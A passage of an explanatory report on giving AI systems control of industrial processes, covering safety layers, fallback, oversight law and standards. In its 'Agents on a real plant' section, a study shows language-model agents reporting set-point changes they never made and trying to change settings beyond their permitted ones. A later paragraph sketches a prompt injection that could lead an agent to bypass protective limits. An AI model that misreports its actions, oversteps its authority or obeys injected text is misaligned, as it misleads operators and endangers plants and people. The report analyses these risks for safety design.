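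Yokogawa (2025) describes a later project that followed a similar path, in which several AI agents control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili Gas Plant in Saudi Arabia. The agents trained on a simulator, and the companies then extended the agents' control to more of the process in three phases. The project adds a second customer, but the account again comes from the seller, so it is not independent evidence.

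### Google's data-centre cooling

Google's cooling system also moved from giving advice in 2016 to direct control by 2018, because operators found the recommendations too laborious to carry out. Operators had learned some things from the advice, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment. But the AI could issue commands every five minutes, or 288 sets a day. If an operator spent two minutes approving each set, approval would take nearly ten hours a day at every site.

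Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms, which cover both ends of the connection between the AI and the building. These include the local control system's check, the automatic switch to a neutral state, and checks by software at the AI's end. That software estimates how confident the AI is in each possible action and discards those with low confidence. It then checks the chosen actions against constraints that the data-centre operators wrote.

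The local check matters more for safety because it doesn't depend on the AI or on the connection to it. The first check can still prevent unnecessary switches by removing bad commands early. The two checks are only partly independent if both lists of constraints rest on the same assumptions.

Google also restricted the AI to a narrower range of conditions than the equipment could handle, giving up some savings for safety. Gamble and Gao expected to widen the range as the technology matured. Even with this restriction, they report that each unit of cooling took 12% less energy than before when the system launched, and about 30% less nine months later.

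These are the company's own figures from 2018, after only months of direct control. The design is sensible, but the account does not show how well the safeguards performed, because it omits how often the automatic failover acted or operators switched the AI off. The design does suit cooling, because cooling, unlike the column at ENEOS, already had conventional controls that could take over without a person.

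Google and ENEOS both used human approval at first, then relied on limits with people supervising. The first two sorting questions help explain why this was reasonable. Engineers could write the main dangers as limits on temperature or level, and approving a decision every few minutes would have taken time without adding much protection. Their experience would not be a good reason to let an AI restart a plant by itself.

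A plant that copies this approach needs a test for moving to the next stage, because six months of approvals prove little if operators approved without looking. The test could require a minimum number of recommendations across summer, winter and at least one start-up, and a measurement of how often operators miss deliberately planted errors. After retraining the AI or changing the equipment, the plant should return to the approval stage until the new version passes the same test.

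### What language-model agents may do

A language-model agent is a language model that chooses its own next step and can use software tools, for example to read a sensor or change a set point. The AI at ENEOS can only move two valves, but an agent could make any of the five decisions in the table if its owner connected it to the right tools.

Some developers start by limiting an agent to advice. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) describes an agent that helps engineers program plant controllers. It has four levels of access to tools, and at the lowest it can only write text. When the developers tried it on a small machine that sorts coloured discs, they had to describe the machine's physical layout to the model because the list of the machine's inputs and outputs did not include it. An agent on the vessel could have the same problem if it had the name of every valve but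 not which pipe each one was on.

Building management is at a similar stage. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell*, reports that Honeywell's agents have manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, but the autonomous mode is not available. Honeywell's chief technology officer, Suresh Venkatarayalu, expects people to stay in the loop for perhaps two to three years, after which customers will decide when to switch to autonomous mode.

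At Nvidia's headquarters, Honeywell's agents sort real alarms from false ones, and operators can mark whether they agree with each decision. Honeywell reports up to 90% fewer unnecessary alerts from the building's management system. That figure doesn't measure how many real alarms the agents dismissed, which matters more for safety. The operators' marks could help count those, and would be a better basis for allowing autonomy than a number of years.

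In the chemical industry, Honeywell (2026) has announced AI agents that act on the operator's behalf, and demonstrated them live at a petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi. In pilots, the system predicted trouble an average of five to ten minutes before the alarm. That would usefully add to the 30 minutes that the original vessel's operator has. But Honeywell does not say how many predictions were false, which commands the agents may issue, or whether language models choose those commands.

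### Putting a check between the agent and the plant

Official advice is against letting language models make safety decisions, and researchers have built designs in which something other than the model decides whether a command goes through. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) states that the model should never have authority to carry out an action. These designs resemble the Simplex architecture, with the language model as the unproven part.

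*From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests an AI agent's recovery plans in simulation before using them. When monitoring software detects a fault, the agent proposes a plan. A simulator predicts the plan's effects, and fixed rules check them against the plant's interlocks and limits. If the plan fails this check, the agent receives the reason and tries again. If it can't find an acceptable plan in time, a conventional safety system takes over.

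They tried this on two simulated plants, a unit that mixes liquids and a chemical reactor, using two small language models. The better model succeeded in all 60 runs on the mixing unit and 28 of 30 on the reactor. The weaker one succeeded in 51 runs on the mixing unit and 23 on the reactor. A reactor run counted as a failure if the fallback had to take over, so a failure did not mean an accident.

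On the mixing unit, the weaker model never left out a pump or valve that the plan needed, but it switched on others that should have stayed off. When a pump was wearing out, 71 of the 184 devices the model activated were wrong. Feedback did not always help. When the reactor's cooling valve was stuck nearly closed, the model failed in six of ten runs, even after being told what was wrong with its plan.

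The average run took between 33 and 52 seconds. In 52 seconds, the worst command raises the level in the original vessel by about 4 cm, which hardly matters. In the faster variant, the level rises by 43 cm, most of the distance between the normal level and the fallback limit, so the agent would have time for one attempt at most.

Newer and larger models would probably propose fewer bad plans, but the simulator could still test a plan only against faults that engineers have already modelled. This is the main weakness, as Vyas and colleagues acknowledge. It makes the check least reliable for unfamiliar faults, where a flexible agent would be most useful.

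Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, give even more authority to conventional software. In their design, AI models propose actions, a rule engine can veto any action that breaks a hard limit, and a validated physics calculation determines the final decision. They argue that a model's confidence can't replace these checks because it has the same blind spots as the model. Their strongest results come from aerodynamics and from tracking objects in orbit. Some parts of their nuclear reactor control design are still research goals.

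### Agents on a real plant

Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, let language-model agents change settings on real equipment, a test plant in South Korea that supplies very dry air. Every command had to pass through a safety layer, which checked four things in order:

1. whether the agent was allowed to change that set point
2. whether the new value was within its permitted range
3. whether a person had recently changed anything
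4. whether the change was too large, or came too soon after the last one.

The third check gives the person priority in a conflict without anyone having to switch the agent off. The experiment did not test this check because nobody changed a setting during the runs.

The agents had to bring either the humidity or the temperature into a target range, and succeeded in 12 of 14 runs. The safety layer refused 25 of the agents' 61 commands. Fifteen of those would have changed an off-limits set point, and nine would have exceeded the total change allowed in a run.

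Joo and Kim had told the agents the goal but not which set point they could use, so the agents had to learn the boundaries from the refusals. Their attempts therefore do not mean that they were disobedient. In 11 of the 15 cases they tried to adjust the chilled water, which the plant's documentation recommends changing together with the permitted set point. But the cases show how an agent that knows a plant well can exceed its authority by trying everything it knows to be connected to its goal. On the vessel, that could include the level limit.

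The agents' reports were a bigger problem than their commands. In at least four of the 14 runs, an agent reported changes it had not made. In one run, the agent issued no commands for more than three hours but reported five changes. For four of them, it gave a value it claimed to have read back from the plant. When it noticed that the set point had not moved, it attributed this to the plant.

Depending on the run, 24% to 68% of one model's factual claims had no support in the data it had just received. For another model, which read the plant's data at every turn, the range was 4% to 19%. The first model seemed to do better when it received current readings with every request and was asked again after answering without using a tool, but about a third of its claims were still unsupported.

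The test plant came to no harm, and every run ended with the original settings restored. In a working plant, three hours of reports of control actions that never happened would be a serious incident. A limit on commands can't catch this error, because there is no command to check. If an agent on the vessel reported that it had cut the inflow when it hadn't, the operator might turn to something else while the level kept rising. The level limit would still act at 3.85 m, but the operator would have lost the chance to step in earlier.

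False reports also undermine human approval, because an operator who relies on the agent's description isn't checking the actual state of the plant. The operator's screen should show the valve's measured position and the safety layer's log next to anything the agent writes. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* treats a record of the agent's decisions as essential for investigating incidents. Joo and Kim's results are a good reason to have software separate from the agent keep that record.

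The tutorial also warns of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model reads. For the vessel, a delivery note could contain an instruction to raise the inflow. If the agent can only request an inflow, the limits apply as they would to any other bad command. If it can also edit the limits or bypass an interlock, the same instruction could lead it to remove the protection before the liquid starts to rise.

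## Meeting laws, standards and official guidance

A company that lets an AI set the vessel's inflow may have to justify its safeguards to an inspector or a court. Most official documents about AI in plants are voluntary, while the binding rules for a chemical works mostly predate AI and apply whatever causes the hazard. In Britain, the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 require companies that hold large amounts of dangerous substances to take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents. In the United States, the process safety rule for highly hazardous chemicals requires companies to assess changes to their technology or equipment before making them. Giving an AI control of the inlet valve is such a change, and retraining the AI probably is too.

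### The joint guidance of December 2025

On 3 December 2025, CISA and its partners in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK published guidance that is the closest thing to an international position on AI in industrial plants. They advise owners of critical infrastructure to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's output falls below a safety or performance standard. They say every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. They also want language models kept out of safety decisions.

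The guidance is voluntary. Its disclaimer says it imposes no requirements and does not override existing legal duties. A customer or insurer could still write it into a contract.

The agencies do not say which safeguard should prevail if a plant can't have both. NSA (2025), one of the US agencies involved, lists human involvement in critical decisions and fail-safe mechanisms one after the other. The original vessel has time for both, but the faster variant leaves an operator too little time to step in. The agencies warn that trouble with an AI in direct control can escalate before operators notice. They suggest using safety thresholds and alternative sensors to add points where a person can intervene, but this would not help with the faster vessel. Since they advise limiting direct AI control rather than banning it, a company could reasonably rely on automatic fallback for that vessel and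 explain why.

The guidance fits advisory systems better than AI that moves valves, because the agencies prefer to send data out of the control network to the AI without giving the AI lasting access to that network. An AI that controls the inflow needs some access, so the company should let it send only requested inflows, which conventional logic then checks.

To show that it has followed the guidance, a company would need logs of the AI's inputs and outputs, recorded under an identity clearly distinct from any human user's. It would also need results from tests run outside the live plant, the expected rates of false alarms and missed faults, and an emergency plan that covers bypassing or replacing the AI. The agencies also want supplier contracts to give the plant control over disabling AI features and require suppliers to report any sign that their AI can give improper advice.

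### When the EU AI Act treats a plant's AI as high-risk

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main duties on oversight and robustness apply only to AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. For infrastructure, McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing on the European Commission's draft guidelines, lists three conditions that a system must meet:

- The AI is intended as a safety component.
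- It is for managing or operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
- A national authority has designated the organisation using it as a "critical entity" under a separate EU law.

Chemical manufacturing is not on the list, so the vessel's AI would not be high-risk by this route in an ordinary chemical plant. If the vessel held drinking water for a designated utility, the classification would depend on whether the AI was a safety component.

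The EU rewrote the definition of a safety component in July 2026. The new text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers components whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure endangers people or property. It excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance or automation, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the new test as narrower. The vessel's AI is meant to keep the process running efficiently, but it may still qualify as a safety component because its worst command could cause an overflow.

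Separate automatic protection could help the company argue that a failure of the AI would not endanger anyone. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, does not class a tool that predicts when gas pipelines need maintenance as high-risk, partly because the existing safety systems keep working independently. For similar reasons, it also excludes a tool that forecasts electricity demand. But neither tool controls equipment, and the Commission does class an AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk. For data centres, it classes an AI that controls fire alarms as high-risk but not one that predicts network load, and it gives no example on cooling.

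Human approval is a less certain way to avoid the high-risk classification. The European Commission excludes an AI that warns a grid control room of likely outages, because it only adds to the operator's options. But it includes an AI that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdown, although there, too, a person may make the decisions. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

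An AI that supervises another system's safety function also counts as a safety component, according to McCann FitzGerald's summary. If the vessel's AI could adjust the 3.85 m fallback limit, the company would find it much harder to argue that the AI was only an efficiency tool.

AI can also count as high-risk when it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment, if that product needs an independent assessment. The open vessel is not pressure equipment, but a reactor in the same plant might be.

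These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date for infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A system in use before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that retrains its AI every month should record what changes each time, because it may have to show that the design has not changed significantly.

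The delay is partly due to missing technical standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has formally recognised, is legally presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one such standard had appeared, on quality management. A company still has to show for itself that its human oversight and fallback arrangements comply.

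### Oversight is compulsory, fallback is optional

Article 14 of the Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the setting and the AI's autonomy. The Act does not require a person to approve every command, so human supervision with a working stop control could be enough for the original vessel.

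Article 14 also requires that people overseeing the system be able to remain aware of automation bias. A warning on the screen might satisfy the wording, but in Skitka's experiment training about this bias helped only a little. Records of how often overseers catch planted errors would be much better evidence that oversight is effective. Article 26 requires the company using the AI to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months.

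The wording on fallback is weaker. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to be robust, and developers may achieve this through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. The faster vessel needs the stronger requirement to be on fallback, because only automatic fallback can protect it. An assessor could still insist on fallback under Article 9, which requires developers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible.

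The stop control also needs a fallback, because disconnecting the AI does not by itself put the vessel in a safe state. A test of the stop control should therefore record whether the AI disconnected and what the valve and the level did afterwards.

### Machines with built-in AI

The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It covers many of the pumps, compressors and robots around a simple storage tank, but not the tank itself. If a machine's control system can change its own behaviour through learning, the manufacturer must ensure that the machine stays within its defined task and range of movement. It must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. The machine must also record data on safety-related decisions, and this data must be available for a year. Safety components that learn in this way need an independent assessment.

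The July 2026 changes removed most of the AI Act's direct requirements for machinery, to avoid two overlapping sets of rules. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and that these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes, manufacturers have no harmonised machinery standards on AI, but the essential safety requirements still apply in full.

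### What functional safety standards allow

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 adapts it for the process industries. Regulators use both as benchmarks, though neither is law. HSE calls the British edition of IEC 61511 relevant good practice, so a company that departs from it should expect to explain why its own approach is at least as safe.

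IEC 61511 allows an operator to be part of a safety instrumented system. Under HSE's approach, a plant that claims the usual tenfold risk reduction for an operator's response to an alarm must manage that alarm more strictly than ordinary ones, with its own documentation, training, maintenance and testing.

An approval step does not fit this scheme, because HSE's guidance covers responses to alarms and excludes tasks in which the operator's own failure would start the accident. Approving the vessel's worst command is arguably such a task. The guidance also gives no figure for operator reliability, so a company that wants credit for human approval would have to measure this itself.

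IEC 61511 allows a plant to credit each safeguard in the ordinary control system with reducing risk by a factor of 10 at most. If a fault in that control system starts the accident, the plant may count only one such safeguard. This matters for the vessel if the AI, the 2.5 m alarm and the fallback logic all run in the same system.

Suppose the AI makes 3.5 bad recommendations a year, each of which would cause an overflow if nothing intervened, and the company will accept one overflow in 10,000 years. The safeguards must then reduce the risk by a factor of 35,000. The standards grade safety instrumented systems by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, with each level ten times as demanding as the one below.

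| Arrangement | Credit before the safety instrumented system | Reduction still needed | Level required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm and fallback both in the ordinary control system | 10 | 3,500 | SIL 3 |
| Fallback on separate hardware with its own sensor and valve | 100 | 350 | SIL 2 |

SIL 3 systems are expensive and uncommon in process plants, so separate hardware for the fallback could easily pay for itself. Making the AI ten times more reliable would have the same effect, but the company would have to prove the improvement.

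The standards offer little support for putting AI inside the trip itself. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists AI fault correction as not recommended at SIL 2 or above. Designers may still use it if they justify the choice, which they would not have to do for a simple level switch.

### International standards for AI and safety functions

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have begun to fill the gap with *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment (as in the vessel example), and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. As a technical report, it describes methods but contains no requirements, so a supplier's claim to be "certified to TR 5469" should prompt questions.

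Its successor, TS 22440, will contain requirements. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024, and the comment period on the draft part with worked examples closed on 11 April 2026. The scope published by BSI, the British standards body, again includes conventional safety functions for systems that use AI. A company can use the drafts to prepare, but an assessor should not treat compliance with a draft as proof of safety.

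### Rules in nuclear power, electricity and medicines

Nuclear rules often require both a person and automatic protection. The design criteria for existing US reactors call for a protection system that starts automatically and still works if the control system fails. Under another US rule, equipment that affects reactor power may operate only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls. An AI that adjusted reactor power would therefore need the operator's consent, and the plant would need automatic protection that did not depend on the AI or the operator. A presidential order in May 2025 told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its regulations by November 2026, so the current wording is worth checking.

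In September 2024, the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They advise developers to consider together how independently an AI acts and how serious its failure would be. The paper sets no new requirements.

In electricity, binding North American reliability standards similarly require both certified operators in grid control rooms and automatic load shedding when the frequency falls too far. An AI that helped run the grid would have to work alongside both, although neither requirement was written for AI. In its May 2025 guidance on AI, Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, asks companies to match human oversight to the risk. The guidance adds no legal duties.

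Annex 22, a 2025 draft EU rule for medicines factories, is more explicit about how far a company can rely on human review. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* reports that the Commission and an international group of inspectors consulted on it. The draft would keep language models out of critical uses. If a company tests a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision, it would have to keep records of that person's reviews, and might have to review every output. Other industries could usefully copy this requirement, because it would stop companies from using human review to justify less testing without showing that the review takes place.

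### Do oversight rules protect people or shift the blame?

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and found that most relied on people to do things that research suggests they cannot do reliably. Having a person involved, he argues, makes a faulty system seem acceptable and lets its developers and owners avoid responsibility. Green would instead require an organisation, before it uses an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works.

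Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a failure as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The legal aftermath of the Tempe crash fits this description. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The blame does not always fall on the person at the controls, however. In the Air France 447 case, an appeals court convicted the airline and the manufacturer.

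Green studied government decisions, such as those about benefits and criminal sentencing, where there is often no physical limit that could replace human judgement. Plants usually have such a limit, so relying on an operator who can't respond in time is harder to excuse. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, makes a milder version of the criticism, arguing that the human in the loop needs a real job.

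The case for oversight rules is that somebody has to be accountable. CISA and its partners say that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety. If no specific person has to stop a failing AI, everyone in the control room may assume that someone else will. Accountability can also improve how well people check the AI. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that people made fewer automation bias errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

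Both arguments are sound, but the named person need not be the operator. On the original vessel, it is fair to hold an operator responsible for responding to an alarm within 15 minutes if they have the training, a working alarm and nothing more urgent to do. On the faster vessel, the accountable person should be the engineer who set the limits or the manager who accepted the design. A company that names an operator should have to show, with test results, that the operator could have caught the error.

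### One file of evidence

The rules overlap enough that a company can answer most of them with a single set of documents.

| Document | What it should contain for the vessel | Where it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard and timing analysis | How fast the level can rise, and whether an operator has time to act | Major-accident law, IEC 61511, AI Act Article 9 |
| Statement of the AI's role | What it may command, what it may never change, and why the company thinks it is or isn't high-risk | AI Act, December 2025 guidance |
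| Tests of the human check | Planted errors caught and missed, good recommendations rejected, and alarm drills | AI Act Article 14, HSE |
| Tests of the fallback | Results from gauge to valve, including what happens after someone stops the AI | AI Act Articles 14 and 15, IEC 61511, December 2025 guidance |
| Map of shared parts | Every sensor, valve, computer and power supply that two safeguards have in common | IEC 61511, nuclear rules |
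| Change record | Each new AI version, limit and bypass, with the tests repeated afterwards | Major-accident law, AI Act exemption for existing systems |
| Logs | The AI's inputs and commands, the operator's decisions and every fallback | AI Act, Machinery Regulation, December 2025 guidance |
| Named people | Who accepted the design, who supervises each shift, and who can stop the AI | AI Act Article 26 |

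Keeping all the logs for at least a year would meet both the AI Act's six-month requirement and the Machinery Regulation's one-year requirement. The vessel's AI might make only three or four bad recommendations in that time, so the company should keep the records of those for as long as it uses the system.

An assessor can test the file by tracing one bad command, such as the worst one the AI could issue at 3 a.m. The file should show who would notice, when the alarm would sound, at what level the logic would disconnect the AI, whether the alarm and the disconnect switch share a gauge, and when somebody last tested the switch.
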